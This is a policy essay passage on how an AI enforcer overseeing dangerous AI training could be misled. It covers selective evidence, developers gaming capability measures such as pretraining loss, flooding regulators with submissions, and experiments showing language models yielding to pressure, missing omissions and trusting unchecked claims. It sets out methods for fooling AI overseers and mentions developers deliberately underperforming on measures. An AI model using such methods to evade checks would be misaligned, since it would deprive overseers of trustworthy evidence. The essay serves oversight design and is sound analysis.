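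More research does not necessarily protect a policymaker from the propagandist. A policymaker with time to hear from five scientists still hears from five when the number of scientists in the field doubles, while the propagandist has twice as many contrary results to forward. Long scientific debates can also help the propagandist when contrary results are common, because each extra round of research produces more of them.

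Facility monitoring might well resemble the hard cases. Suppose laboratories around the world publish small studies, each covering ten data centres, of whether a flat power draw indicates training. If the pattern is only a moderately good sign, some of these studies will find no connection. An operator could forward only those to the enforcer, without writing anything itself.

### Biased production and false balance

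A propagandist that pays for its own studies does best to make them as small as possible. Suppose it wants to discredit a new treatment and can afford to treat 1,000 patients. One study of all 1,000 would almost certainly favour the treatment, leaving the propagandist with nothing to publish. A hundred studies of ten patients each would yield about 26 that it could use. At the extreme, it could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the 450 or so failures, which would suggest that the treatment never works. No policymaker would take a one-patient study seriously, but by the same calculation, studies of ten patients serve the propagandist better than studies of fifty.

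When an industry relies on its own studies to mislead a policymaker, more independent scientists always help the policymaker, because they add honest results without giving the industry more material to use. Weatherall and colleagues think selectively sharing independent research often works better for an industry, at least when many scientists are working on a difficult question. It costs less and carries less risk, and readers cannot dismiss the findings as industry-funded.

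An enforcer that tries to be fair by giving both sides equal time could slow its own progress towards the truth. Weatherall and colleagues also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reported one result for each side in every round, as American broadcasting rules once encouraged. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but never faster than when the journalist picked two results at random, and often much more slowly, because equal reporting hid the fact that one side had more results.

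### How much a wiser reader could correct

These policymakers are easy to mislead. They may count the same study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. They also treat forwarded studies as a random sample, although the propagandist never forwards one that favours the new treatment. Real officials might make both mistakes, but a designer would presumably build an AI enforcer to avoid them.

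Removing the double-counting helps somewhat. When Weatherall and colleagues reran the selective-sharing simulations without it, they found similar results, but the propagandist was less effective, especially against policymakers who heard from many scientists. In the example with 20 scientists, a policymaker who counts every study once breaks even after hearing from about 9 of them instead of 16, which is still a lot of experts to consult on each technical question.

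Modelling the propagandist's selection helps far more, provided that the policymaker knows how many studies were run. Suppose the policymaker hears from no scientists directly and receives five studies from the propagandist, all against the new treatment. If it takes them at face value, its belief that the new treatment is better falls from 0.25 to below 0.02. But suppose it also knows that scientists ran 20 studies and that the propagandist forwards every unfavourable one. It would expect about ten unfavourable studies if the new treatment were worse than the old, and five if it were better. Judging by the count alone, its belief should therefore rise to about 0.83, the opposite of what the propagandist wanted.

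If scientists had run only ten studies, however, five contrary ones would be about as many as a worse treatment would produce, so the policymaker's belief should fall. The same five studies can support opposite conclusions depending on how many studies were run in total, which does not appear in any of them. The enforcer had the same problem with activity logs, because it could interpret silence only if it knew how many facilities kept logs. For published research, a literature search might supply the total. When a company runs studies in private, outsiders may not know the total, which is one reason to make drug companies register trials in advance.

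An enforcer that could not find out the number could ignore whatever the interested party sent. It would then do no worse than if the party had stayed silent, whereas the model's policymakers do much worse. This fits Kamenica and Gentzkow's suggestion that if persuasion systematically harms its recipients, their rationality is probably limited. But the enforcer would have to recognise the propagandist to ignore it, and Weatherall and colleagues note that propagandists often pose as credentialed scientists and sometimes are. They think readers might adjust for filtered evidence, but leave open how and when this would work, and warn that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources lead groups into lasting disagreement.

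Counting studies does not protect against what the philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner call industrial selection. A company funds scientists whose methods already tend to produce results it likes. Those scientists then publish more and train more students, and the company doesn't need to suppress anything. Weatherall and colleagues give the example of a class of heart drugs. Industry paid for studies that measured whether the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, and such studies found them very effective. Studies that counted deaths later showed that the drugs were killing patients. Every result could be true even though the companies had chosen which question was tested.

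An operator that knew its chips used unusually little electricity could fund engineers who estimate training from electricity use, because their methods would underestimate how much training it did. The enforcer would see a large, honest and complete literature on the wrong measurement. It would notice the problem only if it considered which studies nobody had funded.

### Developers' tests of their own models

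Under a ban on "dangerous" training, developers are best placed to assess what a model can do, since they have the models, staff and internal records. But a developer might understate a model's abilities to avoid a restriction, or overstate them to attract customers or support rules that would hurt its competitors.

People accused Anthropic of exaggeration after it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Citing the danger of the model's hacking abilities, the company restricted access and launched Project Glasswing, an initiative of more than $100 million to secure important software. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did as well on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks and had caused no catastrophe. Both sides could cite genuine results, and Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, objected to the sceptics' choice of benchmarks but put the chance that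 they were right at about even.

The obvious remedy for selective sharing is to gather all the public evidence, and in June 2026 the research group Epoch AI gathered all it could find. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* separates discovering software flaws from exploiting them. The improvement in exploiting flaws was real and large, about seven months ahead of the existing trend. The improvement in discovering them was unclear. Project Glasswing had produced a surge of newly recorded flaws, but spending on the search had surged too, so the count of new flaws was not enough to tell how much the model had contributed.

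The outside review supported one part of Anthropic's case and left another open. The reviewers could reach these conclusions only because they compared the model with others and considered what else might explain the numbers. More careful reading could not have closed the gap about discovery, which would have taken a different test, such as giving an older model the same budget and software.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests of Anthropic's model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on isolated hacking challenges and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. These results are better evidence than a developer's report because Anthropic did not choose the tests. But the reporter Tom Quinn noted that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.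 That question mattered most for policy, and answering it depended on a test the institute had not yet run.

Outsiders sometimes have to work from the developer's own material. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examines part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. It says Anthropic's report relies substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and internal monitoring for signs that AI is speeding up the company's work. METR could question that evidence and marked where private information had shaped its conclusions, but readers still have to trust that the internal tests measured the right things.

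This dependence may grow as models improve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is accelerating AI development, so the world needs direct evidence from inside companies. It also reports METR's finding that Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours on a task, near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. The argument seems correct, but it also leaves developers in control of the evidence. Independent auditors with access to the models and the power to set their own tests would reduce that control.

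### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began arguing publicly about which measurement should decide when AI development has gone far enough. The dispute is an unusually clear real example of choosing a test, because the companies proposing the measure would be subject to the limit.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed perplexity as a measure of how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better, and researchers usually quote its logarithm, called the loss. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 to below 0.8 for recent models. A model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Developers could agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when their ability to understand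 and monitor AI had reached some milestone. A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for industry-wide limits with safeguards before each step, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

The measure is attractive for an enforcer because it produces one number, needs no panel of experts, and follows improvements in method that a limit on computing power would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one such metric and quotes a reader who prefers it to computing power because it follows those improvements. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Competitors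 would want to know this, and Pachocki acknowledged that publication gave them a clearer view of OpenAI's position. A disclosure that puts the discloser at a disadvantage deserves more credit than one that doesn't, though this supports the figures more than the choice of measure.

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praised loss as a research tool but gave three drawbacks of using it as a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. Developers could change the measured loss by changing their training or the format of the evaluation. A limit would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

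Kaplan's comparisons show how much depends on the measure. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capabilities index. Some older OpenAI models differ even more. The limits in this table are invented, and the scores are the ones Kaplan gives:

| Model | Loss | Capabilities index | With a rule that loss may not fall below 0.89 | With a rule that the index may not exceed 140 |
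|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | Forbidden | Allowed |

An enforcer using the loss rule would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Under the index rule, it would have stopped o3 and allowed GPT-4.5. Nobody would need to misreport anything to bring about either outcome.

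Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. Ivanov found that downloadable models with the same perplexity still improved over time about half as fast as the best downloadable models, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. If that held for the leading companies, their models could gain about as much in two years under a limit as in one year without it. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, particularly if developers could improve models only in ways the limit didn't cover. They would then put more effort into those improvements, so the true figure could be higher.

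*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the capabilities index puts many benchmarks on a common scale and can score a model that has taken only some of them. Anthropic's version combines public benchmarks with internal ones. Whoever chooses the benchmarks can therefore affect the score, at least for a model that is much better at some things than at others. An enforcer that replaced perplexity with such an index would still be open to influence through the choice of benchmarks.

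Both companies have a stake in the outcome. A limit on loss would restrict a developer that depended on pretraining for its progress more than one that was stronger in reinforcement learning. This doesn't show that either company chose its position for advantage. Kaplan's criticisms would be correct whoever made them, and anyone can check them against the models. Kaplan also offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, and neither company has proposed relying on a single number forever.

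An enforcer would also have to decide what text to measure models on. OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own private code, so Kaplan warns that only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. A common limit would need a common set of text that no developer had trained on. A developer that knew roughly what was in it could leave similar material out of pretraining to stay within the limit, then teach the model the same skills later. The enforcer would probably have to write the text itself, keep it secret and replace it often.

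Kaplan would rather combine several measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A developer would find it harder to deliberately do badly on all of these than to raise a model's loss on one set of text. But somebody would still have to decide how much each measure counts, and the evidence on AI research would come largely from the developers' own records.

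## Submitting more than can be checked

An operator with something to hide could also hand over everything it has. Suppose the suspected facility's twelve logs arrive in a file of 40,000 pages, together with maintenance records, supply contracts and 300 objections to how the enforcer interprets power readings. The operator has withheld nothing and chosen none of the tests, but the enforcer still has to find the logs, and it may have to answer the objections before it can act. The training run continues in the meantime.

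### Outlasting a regulator

*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how participants gain control of a regulator's decisions by sending far more information than their message needs. They can wear everyone else down without persuading anyone. Older accounts of capture depend on officials who want money or a future job, but excess information also works on officials determined to resist. It can even skew a decision unintentionally, because each participant may only be protecting its own position.

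The agency's staff run out of time and concede points that they cannot answer quickly. The industry's opponents also drop out. An environmental group with little money and a stake in hundreds of rules cannot afford to read thousands of technical pages about each one. The agency then loses the people who would have told it which of the industry's points were wrong.

American law rewards this behaviour. Appeal courts limit the length of briefs, but an agency that proposes a rule may not limit the comments people send about it. The agency must consider every comment, and a court may strike down the rule if a significant one went unanswered. A company can generally raise an objection in court only if it made the same objection, in detail, during the comment period, so its lawyers include every objection they can think of. The agency also has reason to write at length. Congress asked for a "concise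 general statement" of the reasons for each rule, but courts have rejected several rules because the explanation was too short, and Wagner knows of none rejected because it was too long.

In the 1990s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote a rule on toxic emissions from chemical storage tanks that required lids with tight seals. The agency could have required monitors or frequent tests to make sure the seals stayed tight, but it only required a company employee to look at each seal once a year. It gave the company 45 days to repair a leak and allowed it to extend that deadline twice without asking permission. Twenty-two companies and industry associations commented on the tank provisions, compared with two public interest groups and four state bodies. The provisions were part of a larger rule with more than a hundred disputed issues, and the final text and explanation ran to over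 195,000 words. Nothing in it explained the lenient inspections or suggested that anyone had objected to them. Wagner infers that the public interest groups and state bodies could not keep up, but this is a guess about why the record shows no objections.

The statistical evidence comes mainly from a preliminary study by Wagner and two colleagues of the EPA's air pollution rules. Before publishing a draft rule, the agency recorded an average of 153 contacts with industry and 0.7 with public interest groups. Industry then sent more than three quarters of the formal comments. Between the draft and the final version, the agency made an average of more than ten changes that weakened a rule and two that strengthened it.

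These numbers fit the theory, but they would also fit an agency that corrected real mistakes when industry pointed them out. Wagner concedes that nobody can separate the effect of excess information from the effects of small budgets and political pressure. Prominent rules tend to avoid this problem because well-organised groups fight over them and force each other to be clear.

That exception matters for a world enforcer. If the United States accused a Chinese facility, both governments would have the staff to read every page, so neither would drop out, but a small state or a research group might. Delay would be a more general danger. Wagner cites an estimate that court challenges delayed American workplace safety standards by two years on average, and an operator might need only a few months to finish a training run. An enforcer need not copy American procedure, and a later section discusses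 limits and fees on submissions. But states would probably insist on a right to be heard before it closed a facility, and the broader that right, the more an operator could gain by submitting more material.

### What commenters on AI policy cite

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether industry overwhelms regulators of AI with technical material. The study counted the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 American federal dockets, the public files for proposed rules and requests for information. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. The paper found little support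 for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture.

Some of the industry's evidence may come through trade associations, which typically represent companies. These associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as the companies themselves. Self-citation was common in every sector, but 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for more than half of it. Those 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that the risk may come from a few organisations that keep introducing their own evidence, rather than from industry as a whole.

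The study is good evidence against the idea that companies out-cite everyone else, but weaker evidence against Wagner's argument. It compares comments of equal length, although differences in length are part of what Wagner complains about. It also leaves out supplementary attachments, which could contain much of the material. A company can write a highly technical comment without citing anything, by describing its own equipment. Many of the 40 dockets had not led to a regulation, so commenters probably had less reason to prepare for a lawsuit.

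Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell what effect the citations had on regulators. Earlier research is mixed. Some studies find that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. But Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may discuss a comment mainly to protect themselves in court.

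Public comments also exclude private contacts with the agency. Wagner's average of 153 contacts per rule covers only the meetings, calls and letters that the EPA put on file, and the agency generally need not record contacts before it publishes a draft. The comments also don't show who paid for the research they cite. If a university cites a paper that a chip company funded, the study counts it as a university's evidence. Tran and colleagues themselves point to industry's large advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. If an enforcer published every formal submission but kept no record of its inspectors' conversations, outsiders would be missing the same information.

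### How honest reports can skew priorities

An enforcer with limited time may make bad decisions even if every report it receives is true, complete and short. Cotton and Dellis (2015), in *Informational Lobbying and Agenda Distortion*, model a policymaker who wants what the public wants and interest groups that pay no money and cannot hide or distort what they find. Lobbying can still make policy worse in the model, because it draws the policymaker's attention to the issues the groups choose to provide information about.

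Their numerical example can be applied to an enforcer that suspects two facilities and can close only one. A correct decision is worth 3 points for the larger facility and 1 point for the smaller. Each has a 40 per cent chance of being in breach, so without more evidence the enforcer would leave both open. It can inspect either one, but loses 1 point by doing so.

If nobody sends the enforcer anything, it inspects the larger facility and always decides correctly about that one. It leaves the smaller one open, which is correct 60 per cent of the time. Its decisions are worth 3.6 points on average.

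Now a competitor of the smaller facility pays for an investigation and sends the enforcer the full result. The investigation proves a breach 40 per cent of the time. The enforcer then closes the smaller facility and doesn't inspect the larger one, because acting on a breach there would mean giving up a closure it already knows is right. The rest of the time, it inspects the larger facility as before. It is now always right about the smaller facility, but it misses a breach at the larger one 16 per cent of the time. The average value of its decisions falls to 3.52.

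A competitor of the larger facility could prevent this by paying for an investigation too. But if closure is worth 1 to the competitor and an investigation costs a third of that, the competitor will wait, because it gains 0.07 on average by investigating and 0.24 by leaving the work to the enforcer.

The loss here is small and depends on several conditions. The reports would do no harm if the enforcer could close both facilities or could not inspect anything itself. Inspecting must also burden the enforcer in a way the public does not share. Cotton and Dellis have in mind a politician with other uses for the time. If the public paid for the inspections and counted that cost, the competitor's report would help, raising the average from 2.6 to 2.92, because the enforcer would inspect less often. An AI enforcer has no personal time to protect, so it would make this mistake only if its designers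 taught it to treat inspections as more expensive than they are.

### Why an AI reader would still need inspectors

An AI enforcer could read all 40,000 pages in the operator's file, find the twelve logs and draft answers to the 300 objections. It could also give a small research group a short, accurate summary of the file so that the group could stay involved. This would remove much of the problem Wagner describes, which comes largely from the limits of human attention.

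But AI also makes submissions easier to write. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* collects evidence on 50 kinds of message that once took effort to send, from job applications to fake whistleblower reports. The strongest evidence is Cui, Dias and Ye's study of 5 million cover letters on a site for freelance workers. As applicants took up AI, the correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the employer called back fell by 51 per cent, and employers relied more on applicants' work history. An enforcer could likewise no longer assume that somebody had cared enough about a detailed accusation to put effort into writing it.

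The enforcer can read in a second a claim that Hall 7 contains 2,000 chips and runs only existing models, but somebody may have to visit Hall 7 to verify it. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) gives a formula for scientific claims that fits inspections equally well. The share of claims that gets checked is the checking capacity divided by the product of the number of claims and the effort each check takes, up to a maximum of 100 per cent.

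Suppose the enforcer spends one cent to read a claim and $3,000 to check it. Its inspection budget of $600,000 a month then covers 200 checks. Suppose also that five of the claims it receives are false, that it picks which claims to check at random, and that checking a false claim always exposes it.

| Claims received in a month | Cost of reading them all | Share the enforcer can check | Chance of catching at least one of the five false claims |
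|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $2 | 100% | 100% |
| 400 | $4 | 50% | 97% |
| 2,000 | $20 | 10% | 41% |
| 20,000 | $200 | 1% | 5% |

Making reading free would save the enforcer $200 at most. Checking all 20,000 claims would cost $60 million.

The extra claims in the table are all true. If instead one claim in every hundred were false, 200 random checks would catch at least one false claim about 87 per cent of the time, even in a very large file. An operator with five false claims to protect would therefore do best to add thousands of true ones, which nobody can punish it for. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) also reports that, in experiments with random audits, a few hidden errors became easier to miss as the number of claims grew. It recommends checking more claims as submissions grow or limiting their length. To keep a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of the five, the enforcer would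 have to check about 900 claims out of 2,000, or 9,000 out of 20,000.

Fewer checks also make lying more attractive. If the enforcer checks half of all claims, a penalty equal to what the operator gains from a successful lie is enough to deter lying. If it checks a tenth, the penalty has to be nine times the gain, and if it checks a hundredth, 99 times. When the enforcer rarely checks, evidence it could verify in principle becomes more like claims it can't verify.

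An AI enforcer could, however, prioritise its checks instead of choosing them at random. *NOVA* (2026), which analyses the use of AI to discover new knowledge, finds that when checking takes far more resources than generating candidates, checking capacity limits the rate of discovery. How many candidates to generate and how many to check then depends on how well one can rank them. If the enforcer could clear 1,600 of 2,000 claims by comparing them with records it already trusted, and the five false ones were among the 400 left, its chance of catching at least one would return to 97 per cent. Nuclear inspectors exposed the Niger forgeries with this kind of comparison, and an AI could make one for every document it received. It could also skip claims that would not change its decision.

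An operator that expected this would make its false claims about things that have no independent record, such as what the chips in a closed hall were computing. It could also hide a flaw in one step of a long argument, which the section on opposing parties discusses. So good ranking would help most against careless liars and false claims about things that other people also record.

Better AI would also make some checks easier. A computer can already check a mathematical proof written in a suitable language, and a monitored chip might report its own activity. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) doubts that such improvements will be enough for science. Even if the best systems become very reliable, anyone can still submit the output of worse ones, and an advance in AI may reduce the effort of producing claims more than the effort of checking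 them. The same seems likely for claims about physical facilities, where a check may require travel, equipment and the operator's cooperation.

The enforcer could give no weight to claims it had not checked. A flood of claims would then not persuade it, but could still keep its inspectors busy. If it received warnings about 2,000 sites and chose 200 at random to inspect, a facility among them with a banned run would have a one in ten chance of a visit. Warnings about more sites would lower that chance, and the facility's operator could arrange for them to be sent.

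### Floods of genuine claims

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for signs that AI is already overloading governments. They define agentic flooding as AI agents straining a public service by causing a surge in the number or complexity of requests, and they count ordinary chatbots with tools such as web search as agents. They scanned services in 12 countries and found 84 possible cases in 11 jurisdictions. Caseloads at some German social courts, for example, rose by 55 per cent in 2025, which the courts largely blamed on AI. Some letters to the courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

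Requests were longer or more complicated in 90 per cent of the cases and more numerous in 60 per cent. In nearly all the cases, people used AI to write the text and did the rest by hand. An enforcer might therefore receive bigger files before it received more of them, and a limit on the number of submissions would not prevent that.

The strain from these surges has so far been moderate, and the study doesn't show that AI caused them. Schmitz and colleagues included a case only if an official or another reputable source attributed the change to AI, and they warn that their method can't support causal or quantitative claims. Some of the increases began before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Officials may also blame AI for a backlog with other causes, although the researchers point out that many officials in different countries would have to make the same mistake.

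Most people involved seem to have acted in good faith. Complicated procedures had long kept people from making claims they were entitled to, and AI lowered that barrier. A few cases were deliberate campaigns, such as mass challenges to voters' registrations, and some people in Brazil sought disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. In a quarter of the cases, governments responded with AI tools of their own, mostly for single steps such as analysing comments or detecting fake certificates. In 17 per cent, they made it harder to submit, which is quicker to arrange but tends to deter poorer and less experienced people most.

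An enforcer could not treat a surge of reports as a sign of bad faith either. Suppose it receives 40 reports a year from employees at computing facilities, a quarter of them correct. It inspects all 40 sites and finds 10 breaches. Then AI translators and writing tools help more employees come forward, and it receives 400 reports about 400 sites, a quarter of them still correct. If it can still inspect only 40 sites and cannot tell the good reports from the bad, it will again find about 10 breaches and miss about 90 others that employees correctly reported.

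## How AI systems weigh the evidence they are given

The calculations in earlier sections assume that the enforcer knows who supplied its evidence and discounts it by the right amount. An actual enforcer would probably run on large language models like today's, which do not reliably do this. Experiments published since 2025 suggest that the best of these models resist open pressure from an interested party very well, perhaps better than people do. They are worse at noticing when the documents they are given are skewed.

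### Whether models discount a source's interest

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first tests whether models account for a speaker's motives by using simple stories. In each story, someone recommends a product, and the model is told how close that person is to the listener and how much they earn from the recommendation, from nothing to $1,000. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other leading models of the time discounted the advice much as people do, with a correlation above 0.9.

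The researchers then gave three of the models 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos. In separate conversations, each model rated the product, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel gained from the deal. A rational reader's opinion of the product would depend on the other two ratings, but the models' opinions barely did. The correlation between the models' product ratings and a rational reader's was below 0.2, and it rose to at most 0.31 when the models were told to consider the channel's motives. The models also did worse on longer messages, which is a bad sign for an enforcer that receives 40,000-page files. However, these models are more than two years old, and newer ones may do better.

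Some newer models still accept a sales representative's claims when they have nothing to check them against. In *Persuaded, Not Informed*, Balakavi (2026) had seven models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, read transcripts of sales calls and decide whether each deal was sound. In 31 calls, the representative said the order fitted the customer's budget or schedule, but the company's records showed that it did not. Every model accepted at least 87 per cent of these deals. The models saw only the transcripts, so they could not have found the contradiction, but they were wrong to treat an unverified claim as settled.

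Adding the records did not help the weaker models. GPT-4o-mini found more of the real problems but also flagged so many nonexistent ones that its fully correct answers fell from 41 in 100 to 18. Claude Sonnet 5, which had the price list and answered a more structured set of questions, got 76 in 100 right, so this weakness may be disappearing.

*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) comes closest to the enforcer's situation. Versions of GPT-6, Claude 5.5, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, in twelve configurations, played an auditor estimating a figure in a manufacturer's accounts. In one case, management had set aside $850,000 for unpaid bills, while the audit team expected about $1.95 million. After each model gave its estimate, someone objected that it was too high or too low, without giving any reason or evidence.

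When the client's chief financial officer wanted a figure closer to management's, GPT-6, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet never gave in, while Claude Haiku did in about a third of trials. Human auditors partly gave in to clients in older experiments, but those studies used different materials. If the financial officer also hinted at a job, the models became less willing to revise their estimates, and GPT-6 and Claude nearly always identified the hint as a threat to their independence.

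But by then the client had influenced most of the estimates. When management offered only an explanation for its low figure, the models stayed close to the audit team's number. When it attached three supporting documents, ten of the twelve configurations moved between 20 and 70 per cent of the way towards management's figure, and GPT-6 Astra moved furthest. The shift may have been reasonable, because the documents were real evidence and the cases had no correct answer. But the client had chosen which documents to attach, and the experiment did not measure whether the models allowed for that. An operator facing such an auditor would gain much more from sending carefully chosen documents than from complaining.

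Objections from people with no stake also worked better than the client's. A reviewer from another firm, who gave no reasons either, shifted the average estimate in seven of the twelve configurations. An interested party could therefore gain by speaking through someone who looks independent, like the secretly funded laboratory in the section on withholding. GPT-6 and Claude Opus rarely gave way unless the objector wanted a more cautious figure. If an enforcer did the same and regarded closure as the cautious choice, it would favour the rival.

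### Noticing a flaw and acting on it

A model may be able to identify the better of two sources and still not use that information when it reaches a verdict. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote 500 scenarios in which sources disagree and gave them to 13 models. When asked directly which source had the better track record, most of the stronger models almost always answered correctly. The researchers then swapped the two sources' records and left everything else the same. The swap reversed GPT-6 Sol's verdict every time, shifted Claude Opus 4.7's choices by 33 percentage points, and had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B's.

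The researchers also varied whether the reports came from independent observations. This shifted GPT-5.4's answers by 70 points but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. The disputes had no right answer, so neither model was strictly wrong. But a designer who chose GPT-6 Sol for its sensitivity to track records would have got a model whose answers, in this test, barely depended on whether two reports shared a source.

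When models weigh several sources, they can also miss errors they would catch in a single source. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. One source had no support from the others but described a sensible method and quoted statistics, which were sometimes impossible. In one case, it gave a customer retention rate with a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points from a sample of 2,400, when the real margin would be nearly 2 points. All six models caught this error at least 95 per cent of the time when they reviewed the claim alone. They were worse at catching subtler errors in other subjects.

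In the discussion, the impossible statistics were nearly as persuasive as valid ones. Adding them to the description of the method increased the source's influence by about 74 per cent as much as adding valid statistics did. Some models relied on the source even after their reasoning described the numbers as suspicious.

Pradhan and Goley conclude that warnings produce general scepticism instead of better judgment, though their results for some models are a little more encouraging. On a scale where 1 means following the lone source completely, a checklist of the exact errors to look for cut Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on impossible statistics by 0.39 and on valid ones by 0.18. For GPT-5.4, the cuts were 0.22 and 0.04. But writing the checklist required knowing the errors in advance, and an operator could choose one that wasn't on it. The study covers no model newer than GPT-5.4, so its results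 may not hold for the strongest models now available.

### Missing evidence

When the operator hands over three of its twelve logs, the enforcer has to notice that nine are missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested language models on a simpler version of this task, identifying which parts of a text someone had removed. Models at the time were surprisingly bad at it, and did worse when fewer parts were missing. Marking each gap with a placeholder helped substantially, perhaps because a model's attention needs something in the text to attach to.

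AI systems that check medical notes also have trouble identifying what is missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a panel reviewed suspected errors in notes written by AI and upheld 32 per cent of suspected wrong doses and 25 per cent of suspected fabrications, but only 6 per cent of suspected omissions. Omissions are harder for a judge to identify correctly because there is no passage to quote, as there is for a wrong dose. The most effective instructions had the judge check the note against a list of what it should contain, so it could look for one item at a time instead of searching for gaps.

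An enforcer could use the same method if it knew that the facility had twelve halls and that each kept a log. It would mark nine logs as missing, which a very simple program could do just as well as an advanced AI. The method fails for records that the enforcer does not know to expect, such as Merck's early analyses of deaths among patients taking rofecoxib.

Neither study tests whether a model goes on to infer from a gap in the evidence what the party is hiding. Jin and colleagues found that people are too trusting when a party stays silent, but this may not apply to AI. A model could probably reproduce the calculation from the section on withholding if asked. The experiments with sponsorship messages and impossible statistics give reason to doubt that it would always do so unprompted in the middle of a long file.

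### Copies, citations and persistence

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models heavily discount exact repetitions of a sentence. In a 2023 experiment, an older model, text-davinci-003, rated repeated statements as more likely to be true. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) reports that the effect of repetition now depends on the model.

Retellings in different words are harder to recognise, and intelligence reports usually take that form. The nearly 100 reports based on Curveball's story, for example, differed in wording. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tried to detect rewritten news stories with standard software that measures how similar two texts are in meaning. For similarity to the original story, the software scored independent reports of the same event nearly as high as rewrites. An enforcer that discarded all similar reports would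 therefore lose real confirmations along with the copies.

Telling a model to count each source only once can also make it weigh evidence wrongly. Three readings from one unreliable meter are worth more than one reading but less than readings from three separate meters. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) points out that counting each source once discards some of this evidence, and that a model given this instruction may discount too much or too little.

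Models differ greatly in how often they give in to pressure. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer exam questions and then face a simulated user who insisted on a different answer. The two GPT-6 models gave in to a wrong user in at most 25 per cent of conversations, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in at least 96 per cent. Llama also accepted nearly every valid correction, so it would have scored very well on a test that measured only openness to correction.

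Stronger wording added little, and it made the GPT-6 models less likely to give in. Claims that the models could not check had more effect. When the user cited a textbook that the model could not consult, five of the seven models gave in more readily, and four became worse at telling whether the user was right. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* similarly found that models weigh a message differently depending on its stated source, even when that source is unconfirmed.

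Basta and colleagues also told three of the models to change an answer only for reasons that held up when checked. This mostly made two of them less likely to change their answers, whether the user was right or wrong, and hardly affected the third. When users claimed authority, Llama accepted 11 per cent of wrong corrections, down from 97, but it also accepted only 38 per cent of valid ones, down from 99.

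A clear rule protected the models much better. In a second experiment, they worked in customer support and could change an account's email address only if the system confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven, including Llama, never broke this rule under any kind of pressure. An enforcer might be just as firm about a rule that depends on a signal from equipment it trusts, but it would have no such signal for deciding whether a training run is "dangerous".

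### Material planted online

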